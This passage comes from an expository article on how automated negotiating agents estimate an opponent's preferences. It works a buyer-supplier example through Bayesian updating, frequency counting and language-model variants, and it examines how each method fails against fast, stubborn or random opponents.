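The first offer, (1, 1), is worth 1 under both hypotheses. This matches the assumed utility, so both likelihoods are at their maximum and the probabilities stay at 0.5. An opponent's best offer is always worth 1 to it because its weights sum to 1, so an opening offer of this kind shows which values the opponent prefers but nothing about the weights. If the buyer had also considered a supplier that prefers low prices and late delivery, an opening offer with the highest price would have been worth at most 2/3 to that supplier. This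 is 1/3 below the assumed utility, which would have reduced the likelihood to about 0.4% of its maximum.

In round 1, the supplier offers (1, 0.75), and the assumed utility is 0.95. The offer is worth 2/3 + 0.75/3 = 0.917 if the supplier is price-heavy and 1/3 + 2 × 0.75/3 = 0.833 if it is delivery-heavy. Without the common factor, the likelihoods are

Price-heavy: exp(−(0.917 − 0.95)² / 0.02) = 0.946

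Delivery-heavy: exp(−(0.833 − 0.95)² / 0.02) = 0.506

The probability of the price-heavy hypothesis becomes

(0.5 × 0.946) / (0.5 × 0.946 + 0.5 × 0.506) = 0.65

In round 2, the supplier offers (1, 0.5), and the assumed utility is 0.90. The offer is worth 0.833 to a price-heavy supplier and 0.667 to a delivery-heavy one, which gives likelihoods of 0.801 and 0.066. Starting from the latest probabilities, the buyer gets

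(0.65 × 0.801) / (0.65 × 0.801 + 0.35 × 0.066) = 0.96

| Round | Offer | Assumed utility | Utility if price-heavy | Utility if delivery-heavy | Probability of price-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 0.75) | 0.95 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.65 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.96 |

The third offer changes the probabilities much more than the second because the formula squares the errors. The delivery-heavy hypothesis is off by 0.117 in round 1 and by twice as much in round 2, which quadruples the exponent.

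The buyer can also average the weights over the two hypotheses. Its estimate of the supplier's price weight starts at 0.50, rises to 0.55 after the second offer and reaches 0.65 after the third. The estimate cannot exceed 2/3, since neither hypothesis puts more weight than that on price. The probability of 0.96 also depends on which hypotheses the buyer considers. Neither fits the assumed curve exactly, but Bayes' rule divides all the probability between them, so the better one can get a probability close to 1 even if both fit poorly.

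### The role of the spread

The value of σ expresses how confident the agent is that the opponent follows the assumed curve. Hindriks and Tykhonov gave no particular value, but they noted that a small σ makes learning faster and can lead to wrong conclusions if the agent is overconfident. The choice makes a large difference in the example:

| σ | Probability of price-heavy after the second offer | After the third offer |
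|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With σ at 0.05, the buyer is practically certain after three offers, even though the price-heavy hypothesis was off by 0.067 in the last round. With σ at 1.0, it has learned almost nothing from the same offers. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, used a σ of 1.0 in a version of the algorithm for language models that negotiate. If utility runs from 0 to 1, offers shift the estimate very slowly at that value.

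Bayes' rule can also make an agent overconfident because it multiplies the likelihoods from every round as if the errors were independent. But an opponent that concedes a little faster than the curve does so in every round, so the agent counts the same discrepancy each time. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining program that limits this effect. The program uses the same normal curve to estimate the opponent's discount factor, which measures how much value a player loses by waiting. After each update, it moves the probabilities part of the way back to their previous values, so no single offer can change the estimate too much. This correction weakens as updates accumulate. If the opponent stops lowering its demand for several offers in a row, the program counts that observation twice.

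If no hypothesis stands out after many offers, the agent can use that information too. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggested that it could switch to a Boulware tactic against such an erratic opponent and wait for an acceptable offer.

### Choosing a counteroffer

To choose its own next offer, the agent computes how much each candidate is likely to be worth to the opponent. It calculates the offer's utility under each hypothesis, multiplies it by that hypothesis's probability and adds up the results:

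Expected utility = Σⱼ P(hⱼ) × u(offer | hⱼ)

The buyer's earlier choice was between two concessions that would each lower its utility by 1/6, a higher price at (0.5, 0) and a later delivery at (0, 0.25). After the supplier's third offer, the higher price gives the supplier an expected utility of 0.96 × 1/3 + 0.04 × 1/6, or about 0.33. The later delivery gives it 0.96 × 1/12 + 0.04 × 1/6, or about 0.09, so the buyer should concede on price.

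This buyer could have made the right choice without learning anything. Price matters so little to it that it can offer a large price increase for the same loss of utility, which is at least as good for the supplier under either hypothesis. The estimate matters more to a buyer with equal weights on price and delivery, which loses 1/8 in utility for each step it concedes on either issue. Before the supplier's offers, each step appears to be worth 0.125 to the supplier, so the buyer has no reason to prefer one to the other. After three offers, the estimates are 0.16 for price and 0.09 for delivery.

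The agent that Hindriks and Tykhonov tested starts with the offer that is best for itself. On later turns, it considers all offers about as good for itself as its previous one and proposes the one with the highest expected utility for the opponent. It lowers its own target by a fixed amount only when it can no longer improve its offer for the opponent this way. It accepts an offer that is better for itself than its own last offer or the one it would make next. The size of its concessions does not depend on the opponent's, so this is not tit-for-tat, but a reciprocating agent can use the same model to choose which issue to concede on.

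### Tests with four and five issues

Hindriks and Tykhonov compared their agent with two others. One used ABMP, a concession strategy based only on the agent's own utility function. The other used the Trade-off strategy, which looks for an offer that is as good for the agent as its previous one but as similar as possible to the opponent's latest offer. It judges similarity from public knowledge of the field and assumes that all issues matter equally to the opponent. Each agent negotiated against the same opponent, which also used the Trade-off strategy.

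In the first scenario, an employer and an employee negotiated over salary and four other issues, with 3,125 possible offers. Both parties wanted the same thing on one issue. When the learning agent started with knowledge of the domain, its offers stayed almost exactly on the Pareto frontier. Without that knowledge, it soon learned the evaluation functions and then gradually improved its estimate of the weights. The Trade-off agent made several offers that were worse for both sides than an earlier one, because it assumed equal weights when the parties had different priorities. ABMP conceded almost evenly on every issue. Only the learning agents reached a deal close to the frontier.

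The second scenario came from earlier work by Faratin and colleagues on buying services. It has four issues with 30 values each, or 810,000 possible offers, and the parties have opposed interests on every issue. The agent under test played the dealer.

| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trade-off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian learning, with or without knowledge of the field | 0.83 | 0.76 |

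Both parties did much better when the dealer learned than when it used ABMP, but learning accounts for only part of this difference. The learning agent also searched for offers that were better for the buyer and equally good for itself, which ABMP does not do. The Trade-off agent does search this way, but it relies on public knowledge of the field. Compared with that agent, the learning agent did slightly better without such knowledge, gaining 0.05 while the buyer lost 0.01.

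The evidence is also narrow, since these results are against a single opponent. That opponent suited the algorithm well because its concessions, which Tykhonov later called "semi-linear", were close to the straight line that the model assumes.

Tykhonov then tested the estimates themselves on generated scenarios with four or six issues and ten possible values per issue. The opponents' weights either decreased evenly, as in the ranking formula, or fell by about half from one issue to the next, as in 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. The main measure was the share of all pairs of offers that the model ranked differently from the opponent. This was 0.5 before the first offer, no better than guessing.

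The error dropped substantially against all four types of opponent. The model learned best when the opponent conceded at a constant rate, and almost as well against the Trade-off strategy. It did slightly worse against ABMP, which makes larger concessions early, and learned most slowly from an opponent that made random offers. Learning was faster with four issues than with six. Whether the two parties' preferences were similar or strongly opposed did not affect accuracy. Starting with knowledge of the field made the model's early estimates more accurate.

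Better estimates led to better offers. Tykhonov measured how much more utility the opponent could have received without reducing the agent's own utility. This loss averaged 0.03 for the learning agent with four issues and 0.04 with six, compared with 0.15 and 0.18 for Trade-off and about 0.3 for ABMP. In the employment scenario, it was 0.03 for the learning agent without knowledge of the field, 0.16 for Trade-off and 0.31 for ABMP.

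### Adding what negotiators say

When negotiators use language, their statements are also evidence of their priorities. Konishi and colleagues kept the normal curve for offers and added a likelihood for statements. A language model picks out remarks such as "price is important to us", and the algorithm assumes that the probability of naming an issue as important equals its weight. In the running example, the supplier would name price with a probability of 2/3 if it is price-heavy and 1/3 if it is delivery-heavy. One such remark would raise the probability of the price-heavy hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.67, slightly more than the supplier's second offer did. The buyer can interpret the remark without a concession curve, but it must assume that the supplier is telling the truth.

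Konishi and colleagues tested this in a simulated negotiation over a new sports facility, with the language model GPT-4.1 playing all six parties. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. All six parties agreed in 37% of runs when the agents had no separate opponent model, in 56% when every agent estimated the others' preferences from offers alone, and in 62% when they also used statements. Statements reduced the average squared error of the lead party's estimates from 189 to 159. However, when only the lead party used a model, adding statements raised the agreement rate only from 45% to 46%. Deals that satisfied at least five parties, including the two with a veto, were slightly more common with offers alone (92%) than with statements added (89%).

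Konishi and colleagues also had the language model guess the other parties' scores directly. Its average error was 163, nearly as low as the combined method's, but full agreement fell to 32% when all six parties used these guesses. The researchers attributed the combined method's better results to errors that were more evenly spread across the parties. A proposal that must satisfy everyone can fail because one party was badly misjudged, even if the average estimate is good.

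The scenario's five issues allow 120 rankings and 720 combinations of evaluation functions, together giving 86,400 complete hypotheses about each opponent. Ten issues would allow more than 3.6 million rankings alone, so Hindriks and Tykhonov also developed an approximation that updates the hypotheses for each issue separately.

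## Faster and different ways to estimate the opponent's preferences

The full Bayesian algorithm updates all n! × mⁿ hypotheses after every offer, or about 35 trillion with ten issues and five possible evaluation functions for each. Speed matters even in smaller negotiations if the deadline is set in real time, because an agent that spends longer on its opponent model has time for fewer offers. In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues left the full algorithm out of their comparison because it was not designed for scenarios with more than 1,000 possible offers. The models they included either simplify the Bayesian calculation or replace it with counting.

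### Updating one issue at a time

In the scalable version by Hindriks and Tykhonov, the agent keeps one list of probabilities for each issue's weight and another for its evaluation function, rather than a probability for each complete hypothesis. If each weight has eleven possible values (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) and each issue has five possible evaluation functions, ten issues require 10 × (11 + 5) = 160 probabilities.

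A single weight does not determine what an offer is worth, so the agent fills in the rest from its current estimates. To update the weight of issue k, it first adds up what the other issues are expected to contribute:

u₋ₖ = Σ w̄ᵢēᵢ, summed over every issue i except k

Here w̄ᵢ is the current expected weight of issue i and ēᵢ is the expected score of the value just offered. The likelihood of a possible weight w is then the same normal curve as before, apart from a constant factor:

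exp(−(u₋ₖ + wēₖ − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

To estimate the evaluation functions, the agent keeps the weight at its expected value and tries each function in turn. It uses the opponent's first offer only to update these functions, since an opponent's best offer gives no information about the weights. All the updates in a round have to use the estimates from before the offer arrived. Otherwise the issues the agent updates first would bias the ones it updates last.

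The shortcut assumes that the current estimates are reasonably good, which is least likely at the start. It also drops the requirement that the weights in each hypothesis sum to 1. This makes no difference when the agent looks for the offer its opponent would like best, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the order of the offers. But Hindriks and Tykhonov acknowledged that dropping the requirement can distort the predicted utility of the opponent's offers, and therefore the learning.

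In the running example, suppose the buyer knows that the supplier wants a high price and late delivery, σ is 0.1, and all eleven values are equally likely for each weight. Both expected weights are then 0.5. The supplier's second offer, (1, 0.75), is worth 0.875 to the supplier under these estimates, but 0.95 under the assumed concession curve. To close this gap of 0.075, the buyer would have to raise either the price weight alone to 0.575 or the delivery weight alone to 0.6. The delivery weight needs a larger increase because delivery has a score of only 0.75 in this offer. The expected weights become about 0.575 for price and 0.6 for delivery, or 0.49 and 0.51 after rescaling.

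Delivery now appears slightly more important than price, although it is the only issue on which the supplier has conceded. The full algorithm moved the price weight to 0.55 after the same offer. Its hypotheses have weights that sum to 1, so it could close the gap only by shifting weight from delivery to price. The scalable version's error also depends on σ. At a σ of 0.5, price has the higher weight, but by less than 0.01.

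The scalable version has one advantage apart from speed. It no longer derives weights from a ranking, so it can represent a supplier with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which the ranking formula cannot.

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested the scalable version on a ten-issue scenario called AMPO versus City, which has about five values per issue and 7,128,000 possible offers. The opponent again used the Trade-off strategy. The learning agents did not stay as close to the Pareto frontier as in the smaller scenarios, and now did about as well as the agent that used the Trade-off strategy with public knowledge of the field. The learning agent without such knowledge and the Trade-off agent made some large moves that were worse for both sides than an earlier offer. The learning agents still reached a deal with a higher utility than the others, and ABMP, which concedes without considering the opponent, did worst.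 Because the test covered only one scenario and one opponent, it mainly shows that the method remains usable at a size where the full algorithm is not.

Several agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition adopted the scalable version. One of them, IAMhaggler, used a more efficient implementation and replaced the assumption of a constant concession with a particular time-dependent curve.

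### Counting what changes and what recurs

A frequency model relies on two rules of thumb, that an opponent offers its preferred values more often and that an issue whose value keeps changing is probably unimportant to it. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) describes both in its survey of the field. The model needs no list of hypotheses or assumed concession curve, and it is especially attractive when there are many possible offers, since counting takes very little time.

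The best-known version comes from a competition agent called HardHeaded. It gives all n issues a weight of 1/n at the start. Whenever an offer arrives, it compares the offer with the previous one, increases the weight of every issue whose value has stayed the same, and rescales the weights. If the increase is ε, the rule is

wᵢ′ = (wᵢ + εsᵢ) / (1 + εS)

Here sᵢ is 1 if issue i kept its value and 0 if it changed, and S is the number of issues that kept theirs. With ε set to 0.1 for illustration, the supplier's three offers give these estimates:

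| Offer | Unchanged issue | Price weight | Delivery weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.75) | Price | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0.5) | Price | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The estimate moves in the right direction without the buyer having to guess how fast the supplier concedes. However, the rule ignores the size of each change. The estimated price weight would be 0.55 if the supplier had gone straight from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), but 0.93 if it had covered the same distance in twenty small steps. The supplier gives up the same utility and has a true price weight of 2/3 in both cases.

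The model scores each value of an issue by dividing the number of times it has appeared by the count of the most frequent value. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) gives the example of an opponent that has offered a Dell laptop 20 times, a Mac 15 times and an HP 10 times, which makes the scores 1, 0.75 and 0.5. After the supplier's three offers, the highest price has a score of 1 and all other prices have 0. The three delivery dates have appeared once each and all score 1, so the scores do not yet show that the supplier prefers the latest. Counting needs many more offers than the Bayesian algorithm to detect this preference, although the opening offer already suggests it.

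An agent called Smith instead bases the weight of an issue on how often its most frequent value appears. In the example, the highest price appears in all three offers, while each delivery date appears in only one. If the weights are proportional to these frequencies, price gets 0.75 and delivery 0.25. Hao and Leung's model estimates only the scores, not the issue weights.

Tunalı and colleagues identified ways modern agents break HardHeaded's assumptions. Many choose at random among offers of roughly equal value to themselves, so two consecutive offers may differ for no particular reason. Later in the negotiation, many also start conceding on important issues and make up for it on less important ones, and the model then starts adding weight to the wrong issues.

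The remaining problem is that some agents repeat the same few offers for long periods to avoid revealing their preferences. Each repeated offer leaves every issue unchanged, so the model adds the same amount to every weight, and after rescaling the weights move back towards 1/n. If the supplier repeats (1, 0.5) ten times, the estimated price weight falls from 0.59 to 0.51, and the buyer loses nearly everything it had learned without receiving any evidence that delivery has become more important.

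### Comparing blocks of offers

To make the model more robust, Tunalı and colleagues compared blocks of offers instead of individual ones. Their agent divides the opponent's offers into consecutive windows of equal length that do not overlap. When a window is complete, the agent compares it with the previous window:

1. For each issue, it counts how often each value appears in the two windows and applies a chi-squared test, a standard statistical test of whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. If the p-value is above 0.05, it treats the issue as unchanged.
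2. For each issue that did change, it uses its current estimate of the evaluation function to check whether the average score has fallen. If so, it concludes that the opponent has conceded on that issue.
3. If it finds a concession on at least one issue, it increases the weights of all the unchanged ones.

The increase shrinks as the deadline approaches:

Δ(t) = α(1 − t^β)

Time t runs from 0 to 1, and Tunalı and colleagues set α to 10 and β to 5. The increase is then 9.7 halfway through the negotiation, 4.1 when 90% of the time has passed, and 0 at the deadline. This decline limits the error caused by late concessions on important issues. If the opponent only repeats its offers, the agent finds no concession and leaves the weights unchanged.

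Tunalı and colleagues also changed how values are scored. They added 1 to every count, so that a value the opponent has never offered does not score 0, then raised each result to the power of 0.25. In the example, the prices the supplier has never offered now score 0.71 instead of 0. That seems high after three offers, but the method keeps the scores of other values from falling close to 0 when an opponent repeats one offer thousands of times.

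The test for concessions relies on scores that come from counting how often each value has appeared, so a value that appeared only recently scores low. A change to new values therefore tends to look like a concession, whether or not it lowers the opponent's utility.

Tunalı and colleagues tested the new window model and HardHeaded's older one by running each inside an agent that used HardHeaded's bidding strategy and negotiated with five opponents in eight scenarios. Over 3,200 negotiations, they measured how well the estimated order of the issue weights matched the true order, with 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. The window model averaged about 0.71 and HardHeaded's 0.43. The difference was largest against IAmHaggler2011, an agent that often repeats offers, where the window model averaged 0.78 and HardHeaded's 0.32.

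HardHeaded's model scored only 0.35 against a plain Boulware opponent. Tunalı and colleagues had included this opponent because it does not strictly violate any of the model's assumptions, so comparing single offers seems to cause problems even in favourable conditions. The window model's results ranged from 0.35 to 0.96 across scenarios. The model also needs enough offers to fill several windows, so it can be used when programs exchange thousands of offers but not in a negotiation of ten rounds.

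### A frequency model in a competition agent

An agent may need only a rough estimate if it uses the estimate for only one decision. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that came second for individual utility in the 2022 competition. The agent updates a frequency model with every offer and uses it near the end of a negotiation to decide on its final concessions. If the opponent has conceded very late, ChargingBoul lowers its own minimum from 0.5 to 0.3. It then repeats the best offer it has received if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, according to the model, less than 0.6 to the opponent. The opponent should accept its own offer, and the 0.6 limit keeps ChargingBoul from rewarding stubbornness with a very one-sided deal.

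Most of ChargingBoul's adaptation comes from a separate model of how the opponent bargains. After each negotiation, it splits the opponent's offers into two halves and checks whether the later half contains more different offers. If it does, the agent splits that half again, and it continues until this is no longer true. The number of splits indicates how late the opponent began to make new offers. With five or more, ChargingBoul classifies the opponent as Boulware and sets

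E = 0.2 × 2^(5 − splits)

for its own concession curve the next time they meet. E has the same role as β in the time-dependent tactics, so a lower E means conceding later. Five splits give an E of 0.2 and six give 0.1. ChargingBoul is therefore a kind of reciprocating agent, but what it reciprocates is the timing of concessions over a series of negotiations. This part of the strategy does not require any knowledge of the opponent's priorities.

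ChargingBoul averaged 0.724 in the competition, 0.001 less than the winner. This score is weak evidence about how accurate its frequency model is, because the model affects few of its decisions.

### Learning from earlier negotiations

An agent that has negotiated for the same service before can use records of those negotiations instead of assumptions about concessions. Coehoorn and Jennings did this in *Learning an Opponent's Preferences to Make Effective Multi-Issue Negotiation Trade-Offs* with kernel density estimation, which turns observations into a smooth probability curve without assuming its shape.

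Each observation pairs the size of a change on one issue between two consecutive offers with the weight the opponent is believed to have given that issue. Suppose a supplier changes its delivery date by 7% of the total range in round 5. The agent looks up earlier cases with a similar change at the same stage and places a small normal curve over the weight in each case. It adds the curves and takes the mean of the result as its estimate of the weight. If most of the earlier weights were around 0.4, the estimate will be close to 0.4.

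Coehoorn and Jennings made a separate estimate for each point in time because the same change can mean different things at different stages. A small change early in the negotiation suggests that the issue is important. A large change just before the deadline may suggest the same if the opponent is giving up something valuable to save the deal. HardHeaded's rule would lower the issue's weight in that case. The method is also fast because the agent does most of the learning in advance and only looks up the answer during a negotiation.

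It still assumes that the opponent concedes on a schedule, and it needs records from opponents that behaved like the current one. The records must also include those opponents' weights. Opponents rarely reveal their true weights, so an agent has to rely on simulations or on its own beliefs about past opponents, and any errors in these carry over to the new estimate.

### Learning from the order of offers

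Buffett and Spencer's classifier infers preferences from the order of the opponent's offers and needs neither records nor a concession curve. According to the survey by Baarslag and colleagues, it applies to negotiations over which items to include in a package, and it assumes that the opponent only concedes and that the value of one item hardly depends on the others. If the opponent first asks for items X and Y and later for X and Z, the second package must be worth less to it, so it prefers Y to Z. The agent sorts possible opponents into classes by such preferences and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the classes that fit the offers.

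This assumption is much weaker than assuming a fixed rate of concession, and it supports weaker conclusions. The agent learns about relative importance only when the opponent gives up one thing and asks for another. The supplier in the running example has not done this in its three offers.

Agents can also learn from offers their opponents reject. The candidate elimination algorithm, another method in the survey, starts with the hypothesis that the opponent will accept anything and narrows this after each refusal. Suppose the supplier offers (1, 0.5) and the buyer replies with (0.75, 0.5), which differs only in price. If the supplier refuses, the buyer concludes that the highest price is important to the supplier. The algorithm assumes only that preferences stay the same during the negotiation. But a supplier may refuse an offer that it would accept an hour later, so early refusals can make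 an issue look more important than it is.

### Combining offers with statements

People and language models also talk about what they want. Konishi and colleagues added this evidence to the Bayesian algorithm. A language model converts each remark into a target and a stance, such as "prefers" or "opposes". The target can be an issue, an option within an issue, or a comparison between two issues or two options. The agent then multiplies the likelihood of the remark by that of the offer:

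P(h | offer, remark) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(remark | h) × P(h)

In the running example, the supplier's second offer alone raised the probability that it is price-heavy from 0.5 to 0.65. If the supplier also says that price is important, which a price-heavy supplier is twice as likely to say as the other type, the probability rises to 0.79.

The multiplication assumes that offers and remarks are independent once the opponent's preferences are given. The method also assumes that remarks are truthful. Both assumptions matter because the opponent can make remarks without committing to anything. If the supplier said five times that price is important, the remarks alone would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.97. Konishi and colleagues suggested adding a reliability parameter to reduce the influence of remarks that do not fit the opponent's offers, but they left this for future work.

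Konishi and colleagues ran each method 500 times in their six-party test. With that many runs, the rise in full agreement when all parties estimated preferences from offers is far too large to be due to chance. Full agreement rose further, from 56% to 62%, when they also used remarks, but this increase is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence that remarks help parties agree is weaker. The evidence that offers alone produce more partial agreement is also weaker, because that difference is even smaller. Offers alone were also marginally better at producing at least one acceptable proposal, at 99% against 98%.

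Remarks had a clearer effect on the lead party's estimates. Most of the improvement came from the environmental group, for which the average squared error fell from 324 to 201, but the error for the mayor rose from 112 to 159.

### Asking the opponent

A negotiator that can use language can ask about the opponent's priorities instead of waiting for the opponent to reveal them. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a language-model agent that does this early in the negotiation. If the answer is unclear, the agent assumes that the opponent's preferences are the opposite of its own. It then checks its assumptions against the opponent's behaviour and revises them after new statements. This gives the agent some protection against false answers. The method of Konishi and colleagues has no such protection.

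The default assumption would work well for the buyer in the running example, since the supplier's weights are the reverse of the buyer's. If the supplier also cared most about delivery, the buyer would expect to get early delivery in return for a higher price, but the supplier would be unwilling. The agent in *ASTRA* also has a rule that resembles tit-for-tat in how it responds to stubbornness. It walks away from a partner that makes no concession for three turns in a row.

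Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave negotiating language models information about their partner's preferences. The models described these preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably get better deals. The models often offered the partner something it valued without asking for a gain on the issues that mattered most to their own side. The opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the parties' actual weights on the issues did.

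Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent is designed to avoid this mistake. Before it concedes, it looks for ways to please the opponent without making itself worse off. Cosentino and colleagues tried to get a similar effect by instructing the models to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

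## When concessions do not follow preferences

An opponent's offers depend on both its preferences and its bargaining strategy, but the other side sees only the offers. Baarslag and colleagues explain in their survey that an agent needs some estimate of the opponent's preferences before it can work out the opponent's strategy. It also needs some idea of the strategy to estimate the preferences. To get around this, the Bayesian algorithm assumes a concession curve, and frequency models assume that opponents hold on to what matters most to them. Hassanvand and Nassiri-Mofakham (2023) consider it unwise to rely on the Bayesian models' strong assumptions about behaviour when the opponent's preferences are unknown. If an assumption is wrong, further offers can make an agent more confident in the wrong weights.

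### A fast concession on an important issue

The supplier in the running example offered (1, 1), (1, 0.75) and (1, 0.5), always asking for the highest price and giving up a quarter of the delivery range each time. A buyer that assumed the curve 1 − 0.05t, with σ at 0.1, ended up with a probability of 0.96 that the supplier is price-heavy (2/3 on price, 1/3 on delivery). Suppose the buyer had instead expected faster concessions:

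u′(t) = 1 − t/6

The assumed utilities are now 1, 0.833 and 0.667, which is exactly what the three offers are worth to a delivery-heavy supplier. To a price-heavy supplier they are worth 1, 0.917 and 0.833, so that hypothesis is off by 1/12 in round 1 and by 1/6 in round 2. Without the common factor, its likelihood over the three offers is

exp(−(1/12)²/0.02) × exp(−(1/6)²/0.02) = 0.707 × 0.249 = 0.176

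The likelihood of the delivery-heavy hypothesis is 1, so its probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.176), or 0.85. This rise comes only from changing the assumed speed, since the offers, the hypotheses and σ are the same as before.

A fast conceder that cares most about delivery therefore looks the same as a slow conceder that cares most about price. More offers of the same kind do not resolve this ambiguity, even though each one moves the estimated probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

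A delivery-heavy supplier could well make these offers. For a loss of 1/6, it can give the buyer one step on delivery or two steps on price, and either concession is worth 1/6 to this buyer. If the buyer then mistakes it for a price-heavy supplier, it will overestimate what a higher price is worth to the supplier and misjudge how much to concede in return. The move from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) lowers the delivery-heavy supplier's utility by 0.33, but a buyer that is 96% sure of the wrong weights estimates the loss at 0.17. If the buyer matches concessions by the utility the supplier gives up, it returns about half of what it received.

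HardHeaded's frequency model adds weight to the issues that stay unchanged between offers, so it does not depend on assuming the right concession curve. But after these offers it estimates the price weight at 0.59 whichever supplier made them, so it is also wrong about the fast conceder.

Chang and Fujita tested opponent models on recorded offers from an extreme opponent, whose demand falls from 1 to about 0.37 in the first 1% of the negotiation. The correlation between the estimated and true utilities of all possible offers was −0.30 for the scalable Bayesian model and −0.48 for HardHeaded's model, so both tended to rank offers that were worse for the opponent above better ones.

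### An opponent that repeats one offer

Suppose the supplier is a hardliner that offers (1, 1), which is worth 1 to it, in every round. The buyer gives a probability of 0.5 each to the true hypothesis and a false one, in which the supplier has a weight of 2/3 on price and 1/3 on delivery but prefers early delivery. Under the false hypothesis, (1, 1) would be worth only 2/3 to the supplier. The buyer assumes the curve 1 − 0.05t and sets σ to 0.1.

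In round 0, the true hypothesis has an error of 0 and the false one an error of 1/3. The assumed utility then falls by 0.05 per round while the offer stays the same, so the error of the true hypothesis grows to 0.05t in round t and that of the false one shrinks. From the fifth offer on, each repetition favours the false hypothesis. Because Bayes' rule adds up the squared errors over all rounds, the true hypothesis keeps its early lead a little longer.

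| Offer | Round t | Assumed utility | Probability of the true hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| 4th | 3 | 0.85 | over 0.9999 |
| 7th | 6 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 8th | 7 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 9th | 8 | 0.60 | under 0.0001 |

In two rounds the buyer goes from being nearly certain of the truth to believing something false with almost as much confidence, though the supplier has done nothing new. By the eighth offer, the curve implies that the supplier is asking for 0.65. The buyer can reconcile this with (1, 1) only by supposing that the supplier doesn't much like (1, 1).

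A hardliner that concedes a little before it stops can also reverse the estimated weights. Suppose the price-heavy supplier makes its three usual offers and then repeats (1, 0.5). The probability of the price-heavy hypothesis rises from 0.96 to more than 0.99 in round 4, then falls to 0.65 in round 8 and 0.06 in round 9. It falls because the curve has dropped below the offer's value to either type of supplier, and the value to a delivery-heavy supplier is lower and therefore closer to the curve.

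Frequency models fail less badly here. With HardHeaded's model, the buyer gradually loses what it has learned but does not reach the opposite conclusion, and the window model of Tunalı and colleagues avoids even that loss. Counting also correctly identifies the highest price and latest delivery as the supplier's favourites, but it does not reveal the order of the remaining values.

Increasing σ makes the reversal gentler but does not postpone it. The same σ² divides the squared errors of both hypotheses, so the true one falls behind at the eighth offer for any σ. With σ at 0.2, its probability is 0.36 after the eighth offer and 0.08 after the ninth. With σ at 1.0, it is 0.49 after the eighth and 0.11 after the twentieth. A σ this large also nearly stops the buyer from learning.

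The agent could also ignore repeated offers. IAMhaggler's Bayesian model updates only on offers it has not seen before, which also saves time. In their comparison of opponent models, Baarslag and colleagues suspected that this was why it did poorly against agents that concede slowly and repeat the same offer many times. The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the supplier offers (1, 1) in rounds 0 to 7, the buyer ignores the repetitions, and the supplier then offers (1, 0.75) in round 8. The assumed utility is 0.60, but the offer is worth much more under either set of weights: 0.833 if the supplier is delivery-heavy and 0.917 if it is price-heavy. Because 0.833 is closer to 0.60, the buyer puts the probability that the supplier is delivery-heavy at 0.91.

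The buyer can avoid this by counting only new offers as rounds. It would then treat (1, 0.75) as the offer of round 1 and get 0.65 for price-heavy, as in the original example. But this discards the evidence that the supplier is stubborn. It also fails against a hardliner with many possible offers, which can keep making new ones that it values almost equally while the assumed curve keeps falling.

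### Random offers

Some agents choose their offers at random, at least within a range of utilities. A single such offer can mislead the Bayesian algorithm. Suppose the buyer considers the two sets of weights equally likely and receives (0.25, 1) in round 2, when the assumed utility is 0.90. The offer is worth 0.50 to a price-heavy supplier and 0.75 to a delivery-heavy one. Neither value is close to 0.90, but with σ at 0.1 the probability of the delivery-heavy hypothesis rises to 0.999. If the next random offer is (1, 0.25), the probability drops to 0.78.

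HardHeaded's model is more stable, because each offer can change the weights only slightly. If all issues have the same number of possible values, random offers leave each issue unchanged equally often, and the weights stay roughly equal. If the numbers differ, the model becomes biased towards issues with fewer values. An issue with two values keeps its value half the time by chance, and an issue with five values only a fifth of the time. With these two issues, the estimated weight of the first drifts towards about 0.7, even if the opponent cares about both equally.

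Baarslag and colleagues included IAMcrazyHaggler, an agent that makes random offers, in their comparison. Using either Bayesian model against it gave worse results than using no model, while all four frequency models improved results. The researchers explained that a frequency model treats everything such an agent has offered as about equally good for it, which is correct here.

Hindriks and Tykhonov advise holding firm when no hypothesis stands out, but this advice is hard to apply because a flat distribution is an unreliable sign of an erratic opponent. With a small σ, random offers make the probabilities swing widely, and the hardliner in the table above produced near certainty in almost every round. With a large σ, the probabilities stay flat even against a perfectly regular opponent. The size of the errors would be a better warning. In the example with (0.25, 1), even the better hypothesis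 was off by 0.15, which its probability of 0.999 does not show.

Holding firm also has a drawback if the supplier is playing tit-for-tat, because the supplier would stop conceding too, leaving the buyer with even less evidence about the supplier's priorities.

### An opponent that copies the buyer

When the opponent reciprocates, the offers that the buyer uses as evidence partly reflect the buyer's own behaviour. In their survey, Baarslag and colleagues call this a "moving target", because the opponent may change its strategy in response to the learning agent's offers.

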